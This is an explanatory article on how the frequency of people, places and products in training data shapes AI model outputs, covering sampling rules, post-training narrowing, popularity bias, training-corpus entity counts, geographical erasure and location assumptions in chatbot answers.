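# How over-representation in training data skews AI outputs, and attempts to correct it

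## How the make-up of training data shapes what a model says

Over-representation in training data means that some people, places, products or ideas appear in an AI model's training text or images more often than some stated standard would warrant. Models tend to name and recommend these familiar items more readily and make fewer mistakes about them. The usual worry is fairness to those that appear less often, such as small countries, lesser-known companies or women in engineering.

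Exposure is how often something appears in a model's training data, and it builds up in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, fits a model to a very large body of text or images. Post-training then turns this pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant, often using human ratings. Either stage can add or reduce skew, so the source of an imbalance can't be identified from the finished product alone. It is easy to confuse three questions: whether an output is skewed, by what standard, and whether frequency in the data caused the skew.

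### Matching the data

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so the penalty is large when that probability was low. This penalty is called the log loss, or cross-entropy.

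Suppose that in some corpus country A follows the words "I live in" 60% of the time, country B 30% and country C 10%. If a model gives the three countries probabilities a, b and c, its average penalty is

−(0.6 ln a + 0.3 ln b + 0.1 ln c), with a + b + c = 1.

Moving a little probability from A to C lowers the average penalty at a rate of 0.1/c and raises it at a rate of 0.6/a. No such move helps once 0.6/a, 0.3/b and 0.1/c are all equal, which happens only at 60%, 30% and 10%. The best predictor therefore reproduces the corpus's own frequencies, with an average penalty of about 0.90. An even three-way split gives an average penalty of 1.10. Putting 98% on A and 1% on each of the others gives 1.85, even though A is the right guess more often than not. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls log loss a "coverage metric", in the sense that a model can't score well if it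 neglects part of what the data contain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as estimating a probability distribution over text. An ideal base model would match its training distribution exactly, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Real models generalise from similar phrases ("she moved to", "he grew up in"), so their probabilities only approximately match the raw phrase counts in the training data.

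Image generators also reflect the make-up of their training data, but through a different mechanism. Diffusion models, the common kind, learn to remove noise from captioned training pictures. When a picture captioned "an engineer" is very noisy, the guess with the smallest average error is a blend of the training pictures that might lie underneath, weighted by how common each one is. Starting from pure noise, a well-fitted model generates different kinds of engineers in roughly the same proportions as in the training set.

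### Why output can be more skewed than the data

A probability is not yet a word. Software still has to pick one, and the picking rule matters a lot.

| Picking rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion (temperature 1) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Drop the unlikeliest words beyond a 90% cut-off | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Always take the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | 0% |

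Temperature is a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78%, 20% and 2%. This makes A 36 times as likely as C in the output, compared with six times in the corpus. All four rows use the same model and data.

Post-training can have much the same effect, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, they found that raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to more familiar wording, measured by the probability a base model assigned to it. Standard post-training rewards high ratings and penalises drift away from the base model. If α is the weight raters put on familiarity and β is the strength of the drift penalty, then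 in the paper's derivation the trained model's probabilities are the base model's raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the country example again gives 78/20/2. The derivation assumes that the competing answers are about equally good, which is reasonable when the task is to name a country or a US state. When asked to name states, models kept returning California and Texas, although mentions of states were more widely spread in the training text used for comparison.

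Post-training can greatly narrow the spread of a model's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to draw from three options with stated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Over 200 calls at temperature 1, it chose them about 98%, 2% and 1% of the time. Pretrained models matched the requested probabilities better, but still not well. In OLMo-2, a model family with a public training pipeline, the average distance from the requested probabilities (0 is a perfect match, 1 the worst possible) grew at each post-training stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Because the prompt supplied the probabilities, the experiment shows a loss of spread but not where a model's favourite answers come from.

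In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Olmo-3-7B on 4,442 open requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted a request as biased when one answer took more than 65% of 30 tries. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end of post-training. They then put the same requests inside everyday scenarios. The share of requests with an answer that stayed dominant after this rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so nearly all the growth was in favourites that depended on the exact phrasing. Pretraining seems to have set most of the stable favourites. Larger commercial models' answers are no less concentrated. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 had a dominant answer to 77.7% of the requests.

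The problem also affects image models. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that models tuned on human preferences with existing methods produced near-uniform faces, styles and layouts across varied prompts.

### Named less often, and known less well

Low exposure also gives the model less to learn from, which no rule for picking outputs can undo. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Similarly, according to *Deep social neuroscience*, face recognition models tend to do better on majority groups, whose pictures are easier to collect.

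How often a model mentions a country and how accurately it answers questions about that country need separate tests. Increasing the temperature to 2 raises country C's share of answers from 10% to about 19% without giving the model any new information about C. A model could also answer every question about C correctly but never mention C unprompted, if its software always picks the most likely word.

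### Counting heads and counting links

Representation bias is a gap between how often a group appears and a stated target share. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the largest such gap across groups. If the target is half men and half women, and 80% of the images show only men, the bias for men is 0.3. Association bias is a link between a group and an attribute. The paper measures it as the largest difference between the share of a group that has the attribute and the share of everyone else who has it. Both measures also apply to a model, with its average output probabilities in place of the counts.

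A dataset can pass on the first measure and do badly on the second. Take 200 captioned photographs:

| | Engineers | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Women | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of people in each of two jobs, and still have an association bias. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women are engineers, that bias is 0.6. A model that matched these proportions would describe an engineer as a man 80% of the time, and a model that always chose the most likely option would do so every time. In the reverse case, with 160 men and 40 women and half of each group engineers, the association bias is zero and the representation bias is 0.3.

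So data balancing, which changes the make-up of training data until its shares or associations meet a target, has two jobs. Adding photographs of women does the first, and may leave the second untouched if four in five of the new photographs show nurses. (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built an algorithm, M4, to attempt both at once.)

### Skewed against what?

None of these measures supplies its own target. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave it open on purpose, because the right shares depend on the context. Three candidates come up again and again: equal shares, shares in the real world, and shares in the training data. Suppose that countries A, B and C really hold 30%, 30% and 40% of the relevant population. The largest gap, in percentage points, then looks like this:

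| Output (A/B/C) | Against equal shares | Against population | Against training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| 78/20/2 | 45 | 48 | 18 |
| 33/33/33 | 0 | 7 | 27 |

The first row matches the training data exactly but matches the population poorly. The last row matches equal shares exactly, but it is as far from the training data as the first row is from equal shares.

Researchers use different baselines to judge model outputs. Zhang and colleagues compared outputs with a training corpus. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) used each country's English-speaking population to find countries that models under-predict. They contrasted this with earlier work on gender and race that had assumed equal shares.

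A model's output can be compared with its training data, with equal shares for every group, or with real-world shares, and each target has a drawback. Comparison with the training data can reveal amplification, where the output is more skewed than the data, but it misses any under-representation already in the data. Equal shares would require a model to mention Eswatini as often as India, despite India's far larger population. Real-world shares aren't neutral, because they depend on whether one counts residents, English speakers or paying customers. For occupations, they also make today's imbalance the goal.

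The choice depends partly on the kind of harm at stake. Representational harm means being demeaned, stereotyped or left out in a system's output, while allocative harm means losing a resource or an opportunity, such as a sale, a job or a loan. Schwöbel and colleagues note that allocative harm is usually easier to measure, since standard fairness metrics can compare decisions, such as loan approvals, across groups. Open-ended text contains no such decisions to compare. The two harms can also overlap. A hotel that a travel assistant never mentions is missing from the text and has probably lost bookings too.

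### How far is it a data problem?

Researchers have long disputed whether skewed output comes chiefly from skewed data, and there is good evidence that it does from studies of when bias appears in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 snapshots of models taken during training, comparing their preference for a stereotyped sentence ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people") with that for a non-stereotyped version ("diligent people"). In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for the stereotyped version rose most sharply within the first 7% or so of pretraining, then held roughly steady through post-training. It was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text, even after controls for word frequency and sentence length. This is a correlation, but it appeared early and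 in two model families. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies have to act during pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that a model's cognitive biases followed its pretraining more closely than the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset).

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2021). Hooker argues that design choices, as well as the dataset, determine how much of the skew a model learns or amplifies. Her examples include training length and differential privacy. Rare patterns generally take longer to learn, so stopping training early reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. Differential privacy limits how far any single example can influence a model, which reduces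 accuracy most for groups with few examples.

Hooker also objects on practical grounds that repairing the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes cause the harm, and to have labels for those attributes and all their proxies. Developers rarely meet those conditions, according to *Bias in the Machine*, and even when they do, a model may pick up on proxies.

More recent evidence suggests that national bias can come from post-training rather than training data. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven base models and their post-trained versions invented disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the odds that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 would favour China rose from roughly even to about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models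 may hold preferences that a forced choice between two letters doesn't reveal. National loyalties and stereotypes may also have different origins, in which case these results don't conflict with those that trace stereotypes to training data.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "data". Post-training also uses data, namely model answers and human ratings, and Zhang and colleagues call raters' preference for the familiar a "data-level" cause. Counting how often something appears in the pretraining corpus can test only the narrower claim that exposure there drives the skew.

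The cleanest tests hold either the training data or the rest of the training recipe fixed. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Overall scores on one stereotype benchmark differed by only 3.94 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44. That category has few test sentences, so some of the spread is probably noise. They also compared 25 training corpora with the rest of the recipe unchanged. Broad patterns of bias stayed similar, but a model trained on a mixture of two corpora did not reliably score between the models trained on each alone. On a second benchmark, models trained on either corpus alone chose the stereotype 60.97% and 61.92% of the time, while a model trained on a one-to-three mixture chose it 63.49% of the time.

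## Counting how often people, places and products appear in an open training corpus

Testing whether exposure explains a model's favourites requires counting how often they appear in its training data, which most developers keep private. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used to train its OLMo models. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often each of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appears in that text, and compared the counts with how popular two OLMo models judged each one to be.

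*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers an indirect method for models whose training data is secret. It estimates how often a term appeared in pretraining from the trained model's internal representation of the term. The estimates had low error even for a model with different training data, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers don't provide.

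### Finding a name in 7.4 trillion tokens

The OLMo text takes up about 27 terabytes and contains 7.4 trillion tokens. Most of it is pretraining text, of which about 76% comes from web crawls and only 0.04% from English Wikipedia, according to *SwaFlow* (2026). The rest comes from later stages, including the 100 billion tokens used in what *Olmo 3* (2025) calls "midtraining", which is meant to improve basic capabilities such as mathematics.

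Reading through all this for every name would take far too long. Mozafari and colleagues used infini-gram, a search tool that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Infini-gram*. It relies on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. Take the five-word corpus "Peru and Chile and Peru". Start at each word in turn, read to the end, and sort the results alphabetically:

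| Text from that word to the end | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| and Chile and Peru | 2 |
| and Peru | 4 |
| Chile and Peru | 3 |
| Peru | 5 |
| Peru and Chile and Peru | 1 |

Everything that begins with "Peru" now sits in one block, and the size of the block is the count. The index stores only the positions in the right-hand column, alongside the original text. To find each end of a block, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that end, and repeats. About 43 halvings are enough for 7.4 trillion positions. Building the index took a week on 16 large machines, but each search is fast. In an example from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, a search counted 2,349,754 mentions of "University of Washington" in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus in under a millisecond.

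A person or place is harder to count than a string of letters because it can go by several names. Wikidata, the public database that supplied the entities, lists alternative names for each entry, but some are too ambiguous to count, such as "us" for the United States. The team therefore used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to select the aliases that refer to only one entity. They then counted the main name and the selected aliases together, without counting overlaps twice.

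The paper describes no such check on the main names, so an obscure person who shares a name with a footballer could be credited with the footballer's mentions. The counts also miss references that don't use a name, such as "she" or "the company". *LMEnt* (2025) catches many of these by combining Wikipedia's hyperlinks with software that identifies what a name or pronoun refers to, but it covers only English Wikipedia.

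### Asking the models what is popular

The team drew 5,000 random Wikidata entries of each of the five types, then kept the 200 of each type with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. They used this smaller set because comparing all 5,000 of each type in pairs would have taken about 750 million prompts, compared with 4.8 million for 400.

The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the direct method, the model scored each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. In the comparison method, the model chose the more popular of two entities and gave a short reason. The researchers ran each comparison three times and used the majority choice.

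The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula, turned these results into a ranking. It gives each entity a strength s and sets the chance that entity i beats entity j at sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). An entity with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

As an outside measure of popularity, the team added up each entity's Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text stops. They compared all of these rankings with exposure using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. When there are no ties, it equals

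1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a model ranks five cities correctly, except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four cities are then one place off, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Only the order matters, so a city with ten times as many mentions as the next counts the same as one with 1% more.

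The table gives each ranking's correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Ranking | All entities | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, comparisons | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, comparisons | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

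The larger model's comparisons followed exposure most closely, with values ranging from 0.722 for products to 0.857 for locations. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that pretraining exposure largely explains the models' popularity judgments.

### How much the correlations prove

The figures for all entities look stronger than they are because the sample leaves out the middle 92%. Preacher (2015) explains in *Extreme Groups Designs* that sampling only the extremes usually inflates correlations, and warns against applying such figures to the whole population.

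Much of the 0.795 correlation must come from telling famous things from obscure ones. A model that could separate the 200 most-mentioned entities from the 200 least-mentioned, but ordered each group at random, would still score about 0.75, because the gap between the groups accounts for 10,000 of the variance of about 13,333 in the ranks from 1 to 400. The correlations within each group are much weaker, at 0.308 and 0.509, although the narrow range of exposure in each group tends to lower them. A random sample of entities would probably give a correlation between these values and 0.795.

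The paper also says that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia, but it never reports the correlation between those judgments and page views. For locations, exposure correlates at 0.826 with page views and at 0.857 with the larger model's comparisons. Given those two figures, the correlation between the larger model's comparisons and page views could be anywhere from 0.42 to almost 1, so the model could follow page views more closely than it follows exposure.

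The results do rule out the simple explanation that page views capture everything exposure and the model's judgments have in common. If they did, the model's correlation with exposure would equal its correlation with page views multiplied by the correlation between page views and exposure, so it couldn't be higher than the second of these. For the 32B model it is higher for all five types, though only by about 0.02 to 0.06, and the paper gives no margins of error. The 7B model's average correlation with exposure is lower than that of page views.

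Even so, page views are only a rough measure of fame. Famous people are also written about in news stories, books and forums, and a model trained on all of that text may estimate fame better than page views do. It can also learn from what the text says, such as a description of a singer as world-famous, which a count of mentions misses.

The results for rare entities are more suggestive, since the larger model's comparisons still correlate with exposure at 0.308, while page views correlate with it at only 0.101. Mozafari and colleagues take this to mean that Wikipedia becomes unreliable for obscure subjects. But the low correlation could also come from errors in the exposure counts, because a shared name could easily distort the count for an entity with very few mentions. The larger model's correlation also varies a lot by type, from 0.137 for rare people to 0.481 for rare products.

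Both models were also post-trained assistants, and the counts exclude post-training data. Post-training can change which answers a model favours, so the study can't show that the judgments come from pretraining alone.

A model can know what is popular without favouring it. It can correctly rank Paris above Poitiers for popularity and still recommend Poitiers to someone who wants a quiet weekend. Popularity bias would mean choosing Paris when Poitiers suited the request equally well. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) tests for this bias in recommendation tasks by checking whether a model's errors vary with how often films and products occur in the dataset. It finds that the bias persists, but how often an item occurs in a recommendation dataset isn't the same as how often the model saw it in training. Neither study connects a count of training mentions to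 what a model recommends.

### When the better-known answer is wrong

Popularity bias is easier to see when the popular answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, answered 65.1% correctly when the three wrong options were random. Its score fell to 58.7% when all three were more popular than the right answer and rose to 67.3% when all three were less popular.

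Several smaller models hardly changed when the wrong options became more popular. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 44.9% to 45.5%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names may sometimes be easier to eliminate because they have little to do with the question. They also stress that, on questions the models could answer without options, 99.8% of the wrong answers they chose were more popular than the correct one. This is weak evidence of bias, because every wrong option in that test was more popular by design.

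A model may pick up a preference for familiar names because it often gives the right answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo-2's pretraining text and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that chooses the more familiar country will wrongly answer France. Across 215 countries and territories, though, the logarithms of mentions and land area have an ordinary correlation of 0.62, which isn't comparable with the rank correlations above. If both logarithms follow roughly a bell curve, always choosing the more-mentioned country gives the larger one about 71% of the time.

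Chan and colleagues tested whether models use this shortcut by training small models, with 163 million parameters each, from scratch. The training text was about a billion tokens of ordinary writing mixed with synthetic sentences that stated correct comparisons. At regular points in training, the team counted how often each country had appeared so far. They then tried to predict the model's answers from three things: which country had appeared more often, which came first in the question, and which was really larger. They measured the importance of each by how much worse the predictions became without it.

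When the synthetic sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases:

1. They chose the more familiar country. This tendency peaked around step 200 of 7,560 and faded by step 1,000.
2. They chose a country by its position in the question.
3. They chose the country that was really larger.

With 0.01% or no synthetic sentences, the models never reached the third phase. With 1%, they skipped the second phase. The early preference for familiar countries was nearly the same in every case, so it didn't depend on how many synthetic sentences the models saw.

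The team then changed the frequencies. In the original mixture, the most-mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned. They selected new passages and synthetic sentences so that countries appeared about equally often, which reduced this ratio to 11. The preference for familiar countries almost disappeared, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. The same happened for comparisons of national income. For people's birth years, balancing the synthetic sentences mattered more than balancing the ordinary text, possibly because ordinary text mentions individual people much less often than countries.

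These experiments provide causal evidence that correlations in a finished model can't, because the researchers changed the frequencies and the models' behaviour changed with them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness, which is that evening out the mentions also changed the subject matter. They dropped some passages about frequently mentioned countries and added others about rarely mentioned ones, which might mean less text about US politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

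For larger models, the team could only observe training that had already happened. They tested OLMo-2 32B on nine kinds of comparison, asking each in both directions ("which is larger?" and "which is smaller?"). At the earliest public snapshot, after 9 billion tokens, familiarity was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 tests, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the familiar answer is usually wrong. A model that knew some of the facts should have switched its answer when the question was reversed. By the end of pretraining, the 32B model correctly chose the larger country in 78.1% of pairs, whichever country came first in the question. The 1B and 7B versions never learned to do this reliably.

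### Right numbers, wrong choice

A trained model can have the relevant facts and still rely on a shortcut instead of using them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for figures such as river lengths, city populations and stadium capacities, then asked them to compare pairs of items. Comparing the models' own figures gave the right answer more often than asking the models to compare the items directly.

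The more popular item in these comparisons is usually the larger one. For example, the more popular country had the larger population in 68% of pairs. Chemical elements are an exception, since light ones such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known. To separate popularity from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions so that the more popular item was the larger one in exactly half of them. They also balanced the order of the two items, the words associated with them, and whether the model's own figures gave the right answer.

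Models were still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one. A model that is right 60% of the time when the smaller item is more popular would be right 66% to 75% of the time when the larger item is. The order of the items had a bigger effect. The smallest Qwen3 model, from Alibaba, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Lehmann and colleagues also measured popularity by page views, so their results show that models favor popular items but don't trace this to counts in the training data.

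These errors raise a fairness concern because they consistently favour the more famous side. When comparing student numbers, models will tend to rank a large university with little press coverage below smaller but more famous ones. If someone uses the answers to decide which universities to fund or visit, the errors cause an allocative harm.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and made the effect of popularity negligible in the 8B and 32B versions. But in the multiple-choice test by Abdallah and colleagues, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, an older reasoning model, still fell from 70.1% to 64.5% when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one.

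## Countries that language models mention too rarely

Countries are convenient for testing whether output is skewed, because a phrase such as "I live in" prompts a language model to name a country, and the results can be compared with population figures. Schwöbel and colleagues used this method to measure what they call geographical erasure, in which a model gives a country far less probability than its population would warrant. The term comes from research on colonialism, where it describes leaving peoples out of the historical record.

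### How the erasure score works

The team selected 127 countries with published figures for the number of English speakers, since the models they tested were trained on English text. For each country, they calculated the probability that a model would complete "I live in" with its name, adding the probabilities of alternative names such as "UK" and "United Kingdom". They then rescaled the 127 probabilities to add up to one.

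A country belongs to the erasure set when its true share is more than r times the share the model gives it:

p_true / p_model > r.

Schwöbel and colleagues set r at 3. The erasure score is the sum, over the countries in that set only, of

p_true × log(p_true / p_model).

In the earlier example, a model named countries A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while their real shares of the population were 30%, 30% and 40%. The ratios of real share to model share are 0.5, 1 and 4, so the set contains only C, and the score is 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.55. Sharpening the output to 78%, 20% and 2% raises C's ratio to 20 and the score to about 1.20.

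A ratio helps detect when small countries are mentioned too rarely. If a country should get 1% of mentions and gets 0.1%, the ratio is ten, but the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, which a measure of the largest gap would probably miss. Multiplying the ratio by the country's true share then gives more weight to errors that affect more people.

The choice of r = 3 is a mathematical convenience. Adding up the same expression over all countries gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and of all whole numbers, 3 brings the erasure score closest to it. The threshold is also lenient, since a country that gets 40% of its due share doesn't count as erased. Schwöbel and colleagues point out that a US guideline on discrimination in hiring treats a selection rate below 80% as substantially different, which would mean an r of 1.25.

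"Geographical Erasure in Language Generation" opens with an example from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Per English speaker, Canada's probability was about 36 times Pakistan's.

### Which countries go missing, and why

A single phrase might give odd results, so the team asked ChatGPT to reword "I am from" and kept 16 versions, such as "My roots are in". They varied the subject ("She", "Our cousin") to make 955 prompts and ran them on ten pretrained models, from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

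Every wording produced some erasure, but the amount varied. Of the 127 countries, 22 were erased by at least one model, and Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were erased by all ten.

GPT-NeoX learned from the Pile, a public collection of text, so the team could count how often each country appeared in it. They weighted the counts by how many times each part of the collection was used in training, then calculated the erasure score for three comparisons:

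| Comparison | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX against English-speaking population | 0.46 |
| Training text against English-speaking population | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX against training text | 0.08 |

The models mention each country about as often as their training text does, and both differ from the countries' population shares by a similar amount. This would be expected if the models had learned the frequencies from the data. Post-training can't have caused the mismatch with population, because these models had none.

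Still, Schwöbel and colleagues say they haven't established the cause. Nobody changed the data to see whether the output would change with it, as Chan and colleagues did in their experiments on comparing countries. The count also includes every mention of a country, so a cricket report from Pakistan counts as much as a sentence about living there. This makes it only a rough guide to which countries follow "I live in".

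How models split words into tokens may also contribute. Models related to GPT-2 split "Uganda" into three tokens ("U", "g" and "anda"), and the probability of the name is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Schwöbel and colleagues note that names with several tokens tend to get lower probabilities, and that earlier research found this mainly affects poorer countries.

The population standard can also be disputed. Figures for English speakers are often self-reported, mix fluent speakers with beginners, and are missing for much of central Africa. One could also argue that a model of English text ought to reflect who writes in English rather than who can speak it. But the representational harm remains even if the model predicts that text accurately. Schwöbel and colleagues worry that generated text will end up online and in the training data of later models, so that countries missing now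 will be missing again.

### Correcting the probabilities

The erasure score is a smooth function of the model's probabilities nearly everywhere, so it can be used as a training penalty. Schwöbel and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model with this penalty, making five passes through their prompts. They changed only the learned constants that each layer of a neural network adds after multiplying its inputs by learned weights. These constants are called bias terms, a name unrelated to social bias. Adjusting them suits a task where the right answer is the same for every prompt, and should do little damage to the model's other abilities.

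The team held back some prompts to check whether the correction would carry over to unseen wordings. They split the prompts in three ways:

- **At random:** three quarters for training and one quarter for testing.
- **By pronoun:** for example, training on "she", "you", "we" and "they", and testing on "I" and "he".
- **By verb:** for example, training on "live in" and "be a citizen of", and testing on "reside in".

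Erasure almost vanished on unseen prompts in the random and pronoun splits, but it fell less with new verbs. In the paper's summary, the average score on unseen prompts dropped from 0.61 to 0.007.

The correction made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 24.7 to 25.9, or about 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a perplexity of 25 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Making the model match the population shares of all 127 countries, including those it had only slightly under-predicted, raised perplexity by almost 20%. Adjusting the temperature, the easiest option, hardly helped. The best setting reduced the score on the training prompts only from 0.572 to 0.564.

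This remedy makes a model more likely to say "Pakistan" when a sentence calls for a person's home country. It doesn't add any facts about Pakistan. The tests didn't cover other kinds of sentences, such as those about where a company opened an office, or measure whether the model would still respond to context. For example, a model completing "It snows all winter here. I live in" shouldn't choose countries in proportion to their populations.

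It is also unclear whether something similar would work on current assistants. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) studied a nearly opposite problem, in which a model mentions the user's country when it is irrelevant. When they gave Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time", it mentioned the country under test in 0.04% of replies. When the model was told that the user was in that country, the figure rose to as much as 31.7%. Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" raised it to 2.9%, with phrases like "in the kingdom of Unknown".

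Col and Chan tried fine-tuning on neutral replies, which made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen3-8B worse. They conclude that small changes to a model's parameters can't remove geographical biases from pretraining. Two attempts are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since the behaviour depends heavily on the prompt, but they are a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 result applies to other models.

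### When the question leaves out the country

People often ask chatbots questions whose answers depend on where they live. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a benchmark of such questions, including "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?" It has 44 questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 locales, such as Mexico for Spanish, for a total of 2,156 answers. The only clue to the location is the language of the question.

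The first measure is how often models give the US answer to questions in the other 11 languages. Some answers match by coincidence, since Indonesia, for example, has the same drinking age as the United States. If models picked evenly among the places where each language is spoken, 26% of their answers would match the US one, but across 32 models 50% did. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.

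Much of this excess is less serious than it sounds. In 17.5% of replies, models gave a correct local answer and added the US one unnecessarily. In another 8.7%, they chose a local answer that matches the US one, such as giving 911 as the emergency number for a question in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. In 6.5%, they gave only the US answer. For example, one model was asked in French when the constitution was signed and gave the date of the US Constitution.

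The measure is also flawed because it counts the US answer wherever it appears in a reply, while the 26% assumes one answer per question, so a model that lists more answers will tend to score as more biased. In every model family tested, the post-trained versions listed more answers than the base models and gave the US answer more often, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two increases. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from longer lists. Even so, a model that answers a question in Korean with the dialling codes for Korea, the US and Japan still includes those two foreign countries and not others.

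Earlier models also mentioned the United States often. For *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) generated text in eight languages with GPT-2 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They linked the people, places and organisations in the text to 246 countries, and about 11.5% were linked to the United States. The ten most common countries also took up a larger share of the generated text than of recent news articles. However, news articles aren't the models' training data, so this doesn't show that the models exaggerated an imbalance in that data.

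*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) put 60 questions about public rules and services to seven American and Chinese models, in English and in Chinese. Annotators read all 2,520 replies and found that which country a model assumed depended consistently on the language of the question. This is compatible with the results of LocQA, where models usually gave a local answer and often added the American one. Either mistake can become an allocative harm, for example if someone misses a tribunal deadline after reading another country's rules.

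### Small countries or large ones?

LocQA's second measure compares countries that share a language. A score of 1 means a country's answers appear as often as they would if every country counted equally. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below. In French, France was over-represented, and Haiti, Congo and Mali were under-represented. Small populations don't explain every low score, since Australia and South Africa also scored below 1 in English.

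Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the scores rose with the logarithm of the number of speakers. A logarithmic curve accounted for 41% of the variation, compared with 14% for a straight line. On that curve, the score rises by 0.19 when the number of speakers increases tenfold.

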